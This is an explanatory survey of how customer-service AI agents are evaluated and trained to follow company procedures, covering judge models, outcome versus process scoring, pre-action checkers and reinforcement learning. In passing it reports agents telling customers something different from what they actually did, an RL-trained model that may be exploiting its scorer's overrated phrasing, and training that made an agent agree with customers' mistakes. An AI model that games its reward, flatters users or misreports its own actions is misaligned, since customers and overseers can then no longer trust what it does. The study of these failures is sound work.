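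Here $p$ is the action, $b_w$ is a block that belongs to it, $b_l$ is a block that doesn't, $r_\theta$ is the score, and $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A pair adds 0.13 to the loss if the matching block scores 2 points higher than the other, 0.69 if the two score the same, and 2.13 if the matching block scores 2 points lower. Reducing the loss during training pushes the scores of matching blocks above those of mismatched ones.

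For the action "verify identity", the matching block might be one in which the agent asks for an email address and an order number. The mismatched block comes from a stretch of conversation with a different label, such as "note the membership level", so nobody had to write any bad replies. Min and colleagues left out the earlier conversation, partly because it distracted the model and partly because leaving it out made mismatched pairs easy to produce.

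To test the scores, three annotators with access to the full guidelines rated 100 replies from each of several sources as compliant (1) or not (0).

| Source of replies | Annotators' average | ComplianceScorer's average | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model told which actions are done | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Model that also predicts the next action | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.21 |
| Same, then trained to raise its ComplianceScorer score | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
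| Human agents | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.24 |

Min and colleagues call the correlation moderate, which overstates most of these figures. Squaring a Pearson correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for in a straight-line fit, and here that share is between 4% and 17%. The average scores also differ. ComplianceScorer rated the last of the three models level with human agents, while the annotators rated the human agents much higher.

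Only 46% of the annotators' ratings of the human agents were "compliant", which is surprising because these were the reference replies. Some of the agents in ABCD probably departed from the guidelines. The two-point scale may also have been too coarse, because it had no rating for partial compliance, such as asking only for a name during an identity check. Whatever the causes, a human reply is an unreliable standard for compliance.

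### Why it passed all three mystery-fee replies

Ghazarian and colleagues ran ComplianceScorer on the three candidate replies to Albert Sanders, the guest who asked about an unexplained fee. The reply that refuses to remove the fee scored 0.85. The two that promise to remove it, which the procedure forbids for a guest, scored 0.86 and 0.88.

ABCD's list for this request ends with "update the order", so ComplianceScorer presumably compared each reply with that action. All three replies are about changing a fee on an order, and the two that agree to change it fit the action slightly better. The program's input doesn't show that Sanders is a guest, because he gave his membership level earlier in the conversation. ComplianceScorer would therefore have to score "I will remove the fee" the same for a guest as for a gold member.

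Adding the earlier conversation to the input wouldn't have been enough for the program to learn branches. In the training pairs, the worse block always belongs to a different action, so the program can do well by recognising what a block is about. It would also need pairs in which both replies concern the same action and only one suits the customer.

### Planting violations

Ghazarian and colleagues produced replies of that kind for TOD-ProcBench's second task, which tests whether models can recognise a violation. They took human replies from ABCD, found the part of the procedure that each one carried out, and had a language model alter that part in one of three ways:

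- Change a number, such as the days a customer has to return an item.
- Replace an action with its opposite or with another action from the procedure.
- Swap actions between branches, so that a gold member gets the rule for standard members.

The model then rewrote the human reply to fit the altered procedure, changing as little as possible. In one example, Sanders wants to change his phone number, and the agent should first ask for the number currently on the account. Under the altered procedure, the agent must not ask for it, so in the rewritten reply the agent asks for the new number straight away. This reply sounds efficient, but it skips both the question about the current number and the identity check.

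A language model checked whether each new reply differed in meaning from the original, and sent 307 of the 2,288 back for another attempt. People then confirmed 1,982 as violations. An equal number of human replies served as the compliant examples, bringing the total to 3,964, so random guessing would score 50%.

Using human replies this way looks risky after the 46% result, but Ghazarian and colleagues reduced the risk somewhat by deriving the procedures from these agents' behaviour and dropping any reply that matched no part of the procedure. A few labels are still doubtful. For example, one reply labelled compliant asks a customer when she expected her delivery, although the procedure depends on when she placed the order.

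The models judged the replies in two ways. In the first, the model received the conversation, the reply and the relevant part of the procedure, and decided whether the reply complied. In the second, it wrote out the rule that the reply seemed to follow, then checked whether that rule was part of the procedure.

| Model | Judge the reply directly (% correct) | Name the rule first (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
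| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.1 | 73.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.8 | 56.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 72.2 | 68.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 70.5 | 69.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 69.7 | 56.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v1 | 68.5 | 68.5 |

Having the judge write the rule first did not noticeably improve any model's score, and it lowered two models' scores by more than 13 points. Ghazarian and colleagues attribute this to the added difficulty of writing the rule. Writing the rule better wouldn't fully fix the method, because it tests whether the reply fits anywhere in the procedure rather than at the current step. "Ask for the new phone number" is a step in the procedure, so a judge could find it there and pass the reply that came too early. Likewise, the mystery-fee procedure includes "remove the fee", but only for Gold and Silver members. Sanders is a guest member, so the judge catches that violation only if it includes the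 membership level in the rule it writes.

### Newer judge models

Judges have improved since then, though they still make this mistake. In *CompliBench*, Yang, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested judges on 318 simulated conversations with airlines, insurers and healthcare companies. The researchers altered about 30% of the steps in the agent's procedure, let the agent follow the altered version, and gave the judge the original. For each turn, the judge had to name the guideline that applied and decide whether the agent had violated it. The table gives the percentages for the airline conversations.

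| Judge | Compliant turns right | Violations caught | Whole conversations right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87.7 | 90.6 | 49.1 |
| GPT-5 | 91.7 | 81.1 | 47.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.2 | 81.8 | 21.2 |
| GPT-4o | 83.5 | 50.6 | 17.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.4 | 28.2 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained for this task | 88.6 | 88.5 | 51.5 |

The last column is low partly because a single error in a conversation of about 15 turns makes the whole conversation count as wrong. The violations were also harder to detect than average, since Yang and colleagues searched for ones that an automatic judge had missed.

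Yang and colleagues greatly improved Qwen3-8B, a small open model, by training it on 1,400 examples with reasoning written by GPT-5. The trained model did better than GPT-5 on whole airline conversations and in the two industries it hadn't trained on. However, the same process generated its training and test conversations, so it may do less well with real ones.

Yang and colleagues reviewed 256 violations that GPT-5 had missed and found that in 180 of them, the model had matched the turn to the wrong guideline. The agent's mistake typically looked like a correct move from another part of the procedure. Asking for the rule first exposes the same weakness.

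GPT-5 was also too strict with compliant turns. In one case, the agent offered to send a link to "this call channel", while the guideline mentioned the customer's "selected contact channel". GPT-5 marked the turn as a violation, even though an earlier step had made the call the only channel available.

### Scoring the outcome

Tau-bench and its successor, tau2-bench, look at what the agent achieved instead of at its individual replies. An agent with a written policy and a set of tools talks to a simulated customer of an airline, a shop or a telecom company. At the end, a program compares the company's database with the state it should be in. Some tasks also check whether the agent told the customer certain facts.

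Results often include a stricter score, pass^4, the share of tasks that the agent completes in all four attempts. An agent with a 90% chance of success on each attempt would score about 66% on average, since $0.9^4 \approx 0.66$.

Comparing databases takes little work, is repeatable, and works however the agent words its replies. But it misses violations that leave the database in the correct state. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports an audit of 1,368 retail runs, in 17 of which the agent looked up product information before verifying the customer's identity. The policy forbids this, yet 13 of those runs still got full marks. This is a small share of the runs, but the audit covered only two rules. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) cites work on the airline tasks by Rabinovich and colleagues, who found hidden policy violations in 8% to 17% of the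 calls that changed data, even when the final database was correct.

### Scoring the process as well

*CXBENCH* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores the outcome and the process separately. Its 120 tasks cover banking, telecoms, insurance, healthcare, utilities and government benefits, all of which have legal rules for how a company must handle a request.

The first example is a customer who disputes a bank transaction. Under Regulation E, a US rule on electronic payments, a bank may require a customer who reports an error orally to confirm it in writing. If it does, it must tell the customer so and give an address. An agent that forgets to do this can file the same dispute as one that remembers, so checking the database won't reveal the omission, but the customer won't know to write in.

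Yu and colleagues turned 55 legal obligations into 53 "rule cards", merging duplicates. The card for this case contains roughly the following:

- **Source:** Regulation E, on written confirmation.
- **Applies when:** the customer reports the error orally and the bank requires written confirmation.
- **Required:** tell the customer about the requirement and give the address.
- **Evidence:** a message or notice in the record of the conversation.
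- **Test:** the agent gives this information before asking the customer to confirm the draft dispute.

The law requires the notice when the customer reports the error, and it doesn't mention a draft. The test is more specific because Yu and colleagues needed an event in the record to measure against.

The grader has two parts. A program checks exact conditions, such as the order of events and whether the submitted details match the ones the customer confirmed. A judge model, GPT-5.6 Sol, handles questions of meaning, such as whether the agent made a promise it couldn't support. It works through a checklist for the task, and for each item gives a verdict, a severity (critical, major or minor) and the place in the record that supports it. A run passes only if both parts pass it:

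$$r_{\text{process}} = r_{\text{rule}} \wedge r_{\text{judge}}$$

Seven models attempted each task once, making 840 runs. The outcome was right in 582 runs (69.3%), but only 116 (13.8%) also passed the process check. Requiring both also changed the models' ranking. DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.1 each got 77.5% of outcomes right, but their scores fell to 13.3% and 21.7% when the process check was included. GPT-5.4 got 64.2% of outcomes right and scored 20.8% with the process check, ahead of DeepSeek V4 Flash.

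The gap was widest in banking, where 94.3% of runs had the right outcome but 5.7% passed both checks. None of the seven models is among the strongest of late 2026, so current agents may do better.

### Is the 13.8% too severe?

The standard is strict because the judge fails a run for any failed finding, even a minor one. An agent that met each of ten independent requirements 85% of the time would meet all ten in only 20% of its runs. About the same share of the runs with correct outcomes here also passed the process check.

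The published counts show how much the pass rate depends on the judge. Of the 466 runs with the right outcome and a failed process, the judge alone rejected 329, the program alone rejected 38, and both rejected 99. Without the judge, those 329 runs would have passed along with the 116 that did, raising the pass rate from 13.8% to 53% (445 of 840 runs). Ignoring only the minor findings would give a rate between those two figures, but Yu and colleagues don't report how many of the 329 runs had a major or critical failure, so the exact rate can't be calculated.

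In one insurance run, the agent never checked whether the person reporting a loss had the authority to do so, which could be serious. It also gave the required notices for a first draft, then corrected the draft without clearly carrying the notices over. A supervisor might consider the second failure a formality, but under this standard either one is enough to fail the run.

The scoring rules also affect the result. In the main test, the agent prepares a draft and a separate program submits it after the customer confirms. When GPT-5.4 could submit requests itself, its score fell from 20.8% to 0.8%, but the rules still penalised agents for doing so. Without the checks on how a request was submitted, the score was 18.3%, so the scoring rules caused almost all of the drop.

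Errors by the judge seem to be a smaller problem than the strict standard. A software-engineering expert reviewed 120 runs by GPT-5.4 mini, with these results:

| | Judge: pass | Judge: fail |
|---|---|---|
| Expert: pass | 23 | 4 |
| Expert: fail | 10 | 83 |

The expert and the judge agreed on 88% of the runs. The expert marked 93 runs as failures and the judge marked 87, so the judge was slightly more lenient. The test wasn't independent, because Yu and colleagues had used the same runs to refine the judge. It also relied on one expert, who wasn't a lawyer, and on one agent.

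Replacing the judge with GPT-6 Astra raised the overall score only slightly, from 13.9% to 14.7% on the 720 runs that both judges scored. But GLM-5.1's score rose by nearly seven points, so the choice of judge can matter for a single model.

The 13.8% is best read as the share of runs with no detected fault. The other 86% had at least one, but not necessarily one that would have harmed a customer or broken the law. The finding that outcome scoring misses many faults is more secure, since even the program's exact checks rejected 137 of the 582 runs with the right outcome.

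### A judge without a checklist

Many companies can't compare the database after a live conversation with a correct final version, because nobody has worked out in advance what the database should contain. They often have a judge model read the transcript instead. Im tested how well this works on 2,160 tau2-bench conversations. When the judge assessed a conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with tau2-bench's own scoring only 56.2% of the time.

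In 11 of 120 conversations that two people had labelled by hand, the agent made a change that the policy forbade, such as cancelling a booking that didn't qualify. The judge passed 10 or 11 of these, depending on the setup, and giving it the policy or the full transcript didn't help. A stronger judge passed 6. When given the policy document, it caught all 11 but also rejected most of the correct conversations.

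A simple program caught all 11 without a language model by comparing whether the task called for a database change with whether the agent had made one. But this check requires knowing the right answer beforehand, and it would pass an agent that cancelled the wrong booking when the customer was entitled to cancel another.

The judge in *CXBENCH* did much better, catching 83 of the 93 runs that the expert marked as failures. The checklist may be the main reason, because it directs the judge to specific requirements. Without one, a judge can overlook failures in a conversation that is polite and fluent. This is a guess, since the two studies differ in many other ways, but a company could easily test it by prompting its judge with and without a checklist.

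A judge needs the record of the agent's actions as well as the messages. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026), a study of banking agents, describes customers who wanted to withdraw from a credit agreement after the deadline. In a typical case, the agent processed the withdrawal, then told the customer that it couldn't because the period had expired. The refusal would look correct to a judge that read only the messages. A rule-based check found the opposite mistake, where an agent explicitly claimed to have completed something it hadn't, in only 0.1% of conversations.

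### Checking before the agent acts

All these checks come after the event, when the agent may already have cancelled the booking. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, put a second language model between the agent and the company's systems. Lookups go straight through. When the agent tries to change something, the second model takes these steps:

1. It reads the proposed change, the conversation so far, the company's policy and a checklist for that type of change.
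2. It marks each requirement on the checklist as met or not met.
3. It either lets the change through or blocks it.
4. If it blocks the change, it tells the agent in one to three sentences what is missing and what to do next.

For example, if an agent tries to book a flight before offering travel insurance, the checker blocks the booking and prompts the agent to offer it. The agent can then ask the customer and try again.

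Reading the conversation is essential here. Of the 43 requirements that Kang and colleagues counted in tau2-bench's airline policy, 29 depend on what someone said or on an earlier lookup. They also give a formula for what a checker loses by seeing only the proposed change $A$ and not the history $H$. If $p(H,A)$ is the probability that the change complies given both, the lowest possible squared error rises by

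$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\operatorname{Var}(p(H,A) \mid A)\bigr]$$

Suppose that 60% of customers are Gold or Silver members, as in the earlier Markov-chain example, and that membership alone decides whether the agent may remove a fee. A checker that sees only "remove the fee" does best by assigning every case a 0.6 probability of being compliant, which gives an average squared error of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A checker that also sees the conversation could identify the members and make no errors. ComplianceScorer had the first checker's limitation when it scored the mystery-fee replies.

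Kang and colleagues tested this by removing the dialogue from a version of the checker without a checklist. It still correctly handled 99% of the attempts that called for a refusal, because it blocked almost everything. None of the 104 attempts that called for a change succeeded.

The full system's main gains were in refusals. The table shows how many of the 50 airline tasks each agent got right in all four attempts.

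| Agent | Refusals (of 24): alone | With PolicyGuard | Changes (of 26): alone | With PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 18 | 24 | 5 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23 | 24 | 13 | 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18 | 24 | 6 | 6 |

GPT-5.4's overall pass^4 score rose from 46% to 58%. When GPT-5.4 reviewed its own proposed changes with the same policy and checklist, the score rose only to 50%, so a separate checker seems to help, though the difference is just four tasks. In the retail and telecom tests, PolicyGuard increased the number of tasks passed by one out of 114 in each.

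These scores still come from tau2-bench, so they miss the same hidden faults. Kang and colleagues therefore also measured the share of changes the agent made without first doing a required lookup. PolicyGuard cut this share from 14.7% to 4.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only from 33.8% to 29.1% for GPT-5.4.

Whether a checker works can depend on the information it is given. Im tried a similar safeguard that relied on a summary of the evidence, and it didn't significantly reduce forbidden changes. In the cases Im traced, the safeguard rejected valid requests because the summary left out the order's status and the fact that the customer had proved their identity.

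PolicyGuard's checklist has gaps because a language model wrote it. Kang and colleagues compared it with the airline policy and found that it stated 34 of the 43 requirements exactly, covered 8 partly and missed one. It also listed a free baggage allowance of three bags where the policy allows four. The checker still receives the full policy, so it may correct such errors, but it isn't guaranteed to.

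PolicyGuard's biggest gap for customer service is that it acts only when the agent tries to change something. In later work, Kang and colleagues point out that it doesn't track the agent's place in the procedure or guide it through missing steps in advance. It also doesn't check what the agent promises, so the agent could tell Sanders "I will remove the fee for you". If PolicyGuard then blocked the change to his order, the agent would have to take back its promise.

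## Training models to follow procedures

A company can also use compliance scores to train the model, so that fewer replies break the procedure. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example replies. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own replies, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Min and colleagues tried both on ABCD in 2023 with DistilGPT2, a very small language model from 2019. Their results are dated, but they separate planning the right step from carrying it out, two skills that later work often mixes together.

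### What the model sees before it replies

Min and colleagues first used supervised fine-tuning to train models that differed in their input:

- **Conversation only:** what the customer and the agent have said.
- **ActionAware:** the conversation plus a line for each action the agent has completed, such as pulling up the account.
- **ActionPlan:** all of this plus the planned next action, such as verifying the customer's identity.

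ActionPlan normally predicts the next action before it writes the reply. Min and colleagues also tested it in a true-step (or "oracle") condition, where the input contains the correct next action from the data.

The researchers used their program ComplianceScorer to rate how well a stretch of conversation carries out an action. The conversation-only model scored 0.50, ActionAware scored 0.60, and ActionPlan scored 0.68 with predicted steps and 0.79 with true steps.

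When the model received all the remaining true actions instead of just the next one, its score fell from 0.79 to 0.60. Min and colleagues suggest that the extra actions confused it. A model given the later actions may also skip to the end of the procedure, which would lower its score because ComplianceScorer compares the conversation with one action at a time. A larger model might handle the full list better.

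### How ComplianceOpt works

ComplianceOpt adds reinforcement learning to ActionPlan, using a method adapted from an earlier one called Quark:

1. Start with the trained ActionPlan model and keep an unchanged copy of it.
2. Give the model part of a conversation and let it write the agent's next turn. A second model, playing the customer, answers. Continue for three exchanges.
3. Score the whole block with ComplianceScorer.
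4. Sort the blocks by score into five groups (quantiles), and give each group its own reward token, a special marker that stands for how good the block was.
5. Train the model to reproduce each block when the matching token is in its input.
6. Write new blocks with the updated model and repeat.

For a conversation $c$ and a block $b$ with reward token $r_k$, training maximises the average of

$$\log l_\theta(b \mid c, r_k) - \beta \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\bigl(l_0(\cdot \mid b_{<t}, c)\,\|\, l_\theta(\cdot \mid b_{<t}, c, r_k)\bigr)$$

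The first term rewards the model $l_\theta$ for assigning the block a high probability. The second penalizes the model according to how much its next-word probabilities differ, at each word, from those of the unchanged copy $l_0$. The weight $\beta$ was 0.05.

Bad blocks are useful here because the model learns to associate them with the lowest token. Quark then adds the highest token to the trained model's input when generating replies.

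Min and colleagues score a block of three exchanges because one turn is often too short to complete an action. To verify the identity of Albert Sanders, the customer with the mystery fee, the agent needs his name, account ID and order ID. "Can I have your name?" is a good first step but doesn't complete the verification. If ComplianceScorer gave that question a low score, the model would learn to ask for everything at once. Scoring a block gives the agent time to ask for each item separately. But the whole block gets one score, which doesn't show which turns helped.

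### When the model has to predict the step

The table compares the two models on ABCD. The last column repeats the human annotators' average ratings for replies where the models predicted their own steps.

| Model | Steps predicted correctly | Score with predicted steps | Score with true steps | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActionPlan | 70% | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.29 |
| ComplianceOpt | 68% | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.35 |

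Reinforcement learning raised the score by 0.08 when the model knew the true step, but the gain disappeared when it had to predict the step. A rough calculation suggests why. Suppose ComplianceOpt does as well on the steps it predicts correctly as it does in the true-step condition. Its average score $s$ on the other steps must then satisfy

$$0.682 \times 0.867 + 0.318 \times s = 0.674$$

which gives $s \approx 0.26$. The same calculation for ActionPlan gives about 0.40. Reinforcement learning seems to have made the model carry out its planned step more faithfully, whether or not the step was right. In terms of the three operations, it improved the wording of the reply but not the choice of step.

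The human annotators favoured ComplianceOpt, but with only 100 replies from each model, a gap of this size could easily be due to chance. They also rated ActionAware slightly above ActionPlan, although ComplianceScorer scored ActionPlan higher.

On MultiWOZ, the collection of tourist-information conversations, ComplianceOpt did keep some of its gain with predicted steps, scoring 0.89 against ActionPlan's 0.85. It also predicted more steps correctly, 75% against 69%. Min and colleagues note that an action in MultiWOZ usually takes only one exchange, while ABCD's procedures are more complex.

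If planning is the weak point, it can be trained separately. *Decoupling Strategy and Execution in Task-Focused Dialogue via Goal-Oriented Preference Optimization* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses one model to choose a strategy and another to word the reply. The first model is rewarded for matching the strategies that a teacher model chose, and GPT-4 scores the second model's replies. On one set of shopping conversations, this approach scored 0.92 on the paper's main measure, compared with 0.86 for a standard reinforcement learning method. That measure reflects how efficiently the conversation gets the task done, including how well the agent guides the customer, so the higher score isn't evidence that the agent follows procedures better.

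### The danger of a weak scorer

ComplianceOpt was trained and evaluated with the same scorer, ComplianceScorer, so its score can rise because it follows the procedure more often or because it uses phrases that the scorer overrates. On MultiWOZ, ComplianceOpt scored 0.92 when given the true step, while the human agents' own replies scored 0.89, which may be a sign of overrating.

ComplianceOpt's wording also became more repetitive. On ABCD, a measure of variety based on three-word sequences fell from 0.77 for ActionPlan to 0.66 for ComplianceOpt. Companies may not mind some repetition, but compliance doesn't require it, since the human agents had a variety of 0.77 and a high compliance score. The penalty for drifting from the original model should limit repetition, but it didn't prevent it here. On MultiWOZ, variety didn't fall.

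The mystery fee shows how such training could teach the wrong rule. Guests have to pay the fee, but ComplianceScorer rated the two replies that promised to remove it slightly above the one that refused. If a promise were placed in a higher group than the refusal, the model would learn to associate the higher group's token with breaking the procedure. If all three replies were placed in the same group, it would learn no preference among them.

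Min and colleagues also prompted GPT-3.5 with the true step, the written guideline and some examples. It scored 0.84 without extra training, close to ComplianceOpt's 0.87. So even in 2023, the main case for training was that it could make a small, cheap model perform like a much larger one.

### Fine-tuning when the instructions change at each step

*A Practical Approach for Building Production-Grade Conversational Agents with Workflow Graphs* (Park, Jang and colleagues, 2025) describes a shopping agent from the South Korean internet company Kakao that helps people choose and send gifts. The agent illustrates a problem that arises when a company fine-tunes a model on its own conversations. Each step has its own instructions, so the step that recommends a product, for example, has different formatting rules from the one that writes the purchase message.

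Ordinary fine-tuning puts one set of instructions at the top of a conversation and trains the model on every reply below it. Suppose the agent wrote its first and third replies under instructions for general chat, and its second under instructions for recommending a gift. If the chat instructions are at the top, the model learns to write the second reply under instructions that don't call for it. With enough such examples, it learns that it can ignore its instructions.

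Park and colleagues solve this by masking the loss, which means leaving some replies out of the training objective. For a step $v$ with instructions $s_v$, user messages or tool results $x_i$ and replies $o_i$, the loss is

$$L_v = -\sum_{i\,:\,o_i \text{ written at } v} \log p(o_i \mid s_v, x_1, o_1, \ldots, x_i)$$

The sum includes only the replies the agent wrote at step $v$. The other replies stay in the input as context, but the model doesn't learn to imitate them.

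To collect the data, annotators talked to a prototype built on GPT-4o and then corrected its mistakes. In a test on 2,100 turns, fine-tuning raised the share of turns with the right tool and suitable inputs from 61.6% to 88.4% for Qwen 2.5 32B, and from 71.1% to 88.7% for Gemma 3 27B. GPT-4o got 88.8% without fine-tuning. The comparison didn't include a model fine-tuned without the mask, so it doesn't show how much the mask contributed. The test conversations also came from the same collection as the training data, which gave the fine-tuned models an advantage.

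### Learning to take the right branch

Fine-tuning can also teach a model to read procedures it hasn't seen before. In *PFDial*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) turned 440 flowcharts into 12,705 Chinese training examples. In each example, the model receives the flowchart, the current box and the user's message, and has to write the next box and a reply. Because the input states the current box, the task tests whether the model can choose the next step without requiring it to track the current one.

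On new flowcharts, a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B chose the right box 97.3% of the time, compared with 86.3% for GPT-4o. The gap was much wider at branches, where Llama scored 96.9% and GPT-4o scored 51.8%. Some of the overall improvement probably came from learning the answer format, because answers had to match the box's text exactly and the ordinary chat version of Llama scored 13.2%. Format is less likely to explain GPT-4o's errors at branches, since it got 91.9% right where only one box could follow. The branches may have been easier than those in real conversations, because GPT-4o wrote the users' messages to fit the chosen arrow.

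Going back to an earlier step was harder. An agent has to do this if a customer corrects an order ID after the lookup. On 80 such cases, Qwen2.5-7B reached 76.3% accuracy when it was trained on backward and ordinary steps together. When Zhang and colleagues instead added the backward steps in a second round of training, it reached only 66.3%, and its accuracy on the ordinary test fell from 96.5% to 76.0%. A company adding a new kind of step should therefore train on the new and old examples together.

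### Training the procedure into the model

These models still receive the flowchart with each request. Long procedures make requests slower and more expensive, so some developers want the model to learn the procedure and work without the document. In *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this with artificial procedures whose if-then rules were one, two or three levels deep. The model handled single requests, not conversations, and its input contained an identifier in place of the procedure's text.

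The table gives the success rates for Qwen3-32B. The last column shows the rates with an added stage of training on paraphrases of the rules, questions about them, and simulated cases in which they apply.

| Depth of rules | Document in prompt, no training | Supervised fine-tuning, 30,000 examples | With the extra stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 78% | 80% |
| 2 | 62% | 42% | 57% |
| 3 | 53% | 36% | 47% |

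For simple rules, fine-tuning worked almost as well as putting the document in the prompt, but it did much worse once the rules were nested. Qwen2.5-32B, a weaker model, gained much more from training. At depth 3, it succeeded only 1% of the time with the document in its prompt and 85% of the time after both kinds of training. Some of TOD-ProcBench's procedures have four levels.

Changing the rules after training is a larger problem for a company. Liu and colleagues gave the trained Qwen3-32B new instructions that overrode part of what it had learned. The model trained only with supervised fine-tuning never succeeded, and the one with the extra stage succeeded 25% of the time. The model without this training, given the document in its prompt, succeeded 53% of the time. Training the procedure into the model therefore loses much of the flexibility of keeping it in a written document.

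### Reinforcement learning with simulated customers

More recent work often rewards the agent for what it does in the company's systems. *MUA-RL* (2025) trained agents on the airline and retail tasks of tau-bench and had them talk with a simulated customer during training. Since then, researchers have disagreed about whether reinforcement learning works better than training on good examples.

Chen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *CoVe*, built tasks from precise goals, such as cancelling a particular order. A simulated customer described each goal vaguely, for instance by naming the items in the order instead of giving its number. Afterwards, a program checked the agent's actions against the original goals. Chen and colleagues used this check to select 12,000 flawless conversations for supervised fine-tuning and to provide rewards for reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small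 open model, and tested it on the airline and retail tasks of tau2-bench:

| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 32.6% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 40.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 51.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 46.9% |

Reinforcement learning made the fine-tuned model worse, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the simulated customer. The supervised examples came from several models, including Gemini 3 Pro, but cost limited the reinforcement learning to one weaker model as the customer. Weaker simulators often treated a clarifying question as the end of the task and left the conversation early, so the agent could fail even when it had done nothing wrong.

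*Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) found the opposite on tau2-bench. With the same amount of data, reinforcement learning improved the agent much more than supervised fine-tuning did, perhaps because the agent could explore a wider range of conversations. A language model assigned the rewards using a written rubric for each task. The two studies used different tasks and rewards, so they don't establish which method is better in general. They suggest that the quality of the simulated customer and the reward matters at least as much as the choice of method.

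Rewarding individual turns, which is meant to show the agent which ones helped, can work less well than rewarding only the final outcome. In *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026) first gave the agent 1 point for a correct action and 0.3 for any lookup. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained this way succeeded on 54% of airline tasks, compared with 58% before training and 68% when only the final outcome earned a reward.

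Lookups were equally common in successful and failed conversations, so Modecrua and colleagues set the reward for them to zero. They also penalised incorrect changes to the database, and the model reached 69.5%. They attribute about 70% of the 14-point gap to a different training setting, the learning rate, so the poor rewards probably lowered the score by only a few points. The improvement from 68% to 69.5% also amounts to only three of the 200 test conversations. The test was an updated version of the benchmark used for training, which may also have raised the score.

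Outcome rewards, like outcome scores, miss required checks that leave no trace in the final record, so training on them doesn't teach an agent to make those checks. Giving lookups zero reward makes sense if the only aim is a correct database. *CoVe* can likewise miss a skipped check, because its checker accepts any sequence of actions that achieves the goals. Its tasks also start from actions the agent can take, so they give it little practice with cases like Sanders's, where it should refuse.

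### Simulated customers and real ones

The payments company Ant International has trained and deployed an agent that helps merchants with refunds, settlements and similar matters. In *How to Train a Real-World Silicon Concierge?*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026) describe training fairly stable procedures into an 8-billion-parameter model while keeping fast-changing facts, such as exchange rates, outside it. They then used reinforcement learning with simulated customers. In a live comparison with the company's previous system of separate modules, the agent resolved 83.3% of inquiries without a human, up from 64.3%, and the response time fell from 18.7 to 8 seconds.

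These gains come from replacing the whole system, so they don't show how much reinforcement learning contributed. The resolution rate also doesn't measure compliance, since an agent that skips an identity check to satisfy an impatient merchant might resolve more inquiries.

Customer-service experts judged 95.8% of the simulated customers to be human or possibly human, compared with 96.7% of real customers. But the simulated customers' satisfaction had almost no relation to how real customers behaved, with an agreement score of 0.04, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They asked for a human agent in 1.7% of cases, while about 10% of real customers did. They were too easily satisfied, so the agent got little practice with people who complain or refuse to accept an answer.

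Ant International's team also found that ordinary reinforcement learning made the agent more likely to agree with customers' mistakes, because agreeing earned a higher reward for customer satisfaction. They then rewarded justified refusals and let any compliance violation override the rest of the score. They plan to reward the simulated customer for getting the agent to break a rule, so that the agent can practise refusing someone who keeps asking.

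## Whether the model or a separate program should keep track of the procedure

Besides training a model to follow a procedure, a company can reduce what the model has to keep track of. In orchestration, a separate program stores the procedure, tracks the current step and gives the model one step at a time. The alternative is to put the whole procedure in the prompt and have the model track the current step itself. Several studies since early 2025 have compared the two approaches, with conflicting results.

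### The mystery fee both ways

The mystery-fee procedure, under which a guest like Albert Sanders has to pay the fee, shows how the two arrangements differ.

With the whole procedure in the prompt, every turn works the same way:

1. The model receives the full procedure, the conversation so far, the results of any lookups, and a list of all the tools it can use.
2. It works out which step it has reached and which one comes next.
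3. It either replies to Sanders or calls a tool. If it calls a tool, the result is added to its input and it returns to the second step.

Only the model's own judgement stops it from removing the fee too early.

With orchestration, the model and the program divide the work. Suppose the lookup finds that the company made an error:

| What Sanders provides | What the model passes on | What the program does |
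|---|---|---|
| A question about a fee | The type of request | Starts the fee procedure and tells the model to ask for his name, account ID and order ID |
| His name and both IDs | Three values | Verifies his identity, looks up the fee, and tells the model to ask for his membership level |
| His level, guest | One value | Picks the branch for guests and tells the model to explain that the fee stays |

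The model never sees the instruction to remove a fee, or the tool for doing it. In terms of the earlier formula, the program takes over the first two factors. The step reached, $\ell$, is a stored value, and a rule taken from the procedure $G$ gives the next step:

$$n = f_G(\ell, v, D)$$

Here $v$ stands for the values the model has extracted from the customer's messages, and $D$ for the lookup results. The model can still get $v$ wrong. If it records "gold" when Sanders said "guest", the program will follow the wrong branch.

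ASAPP's *Step-Based Flows* describes a commercial product built this way. The model collects the details for one step and signals the program, which checks them and calls the company's systems. Before the model replies again, the program runs any further steps that need nothing from the customer. If a customer who is updating a booking asks about baggage allowances, the agent answers and then returns to the booking. ASAPP claims that the model can't misrepresent the result of a lookup because it takes no part in the lookup. But the model still has to put the result into words for the customer, and could get it wrong.

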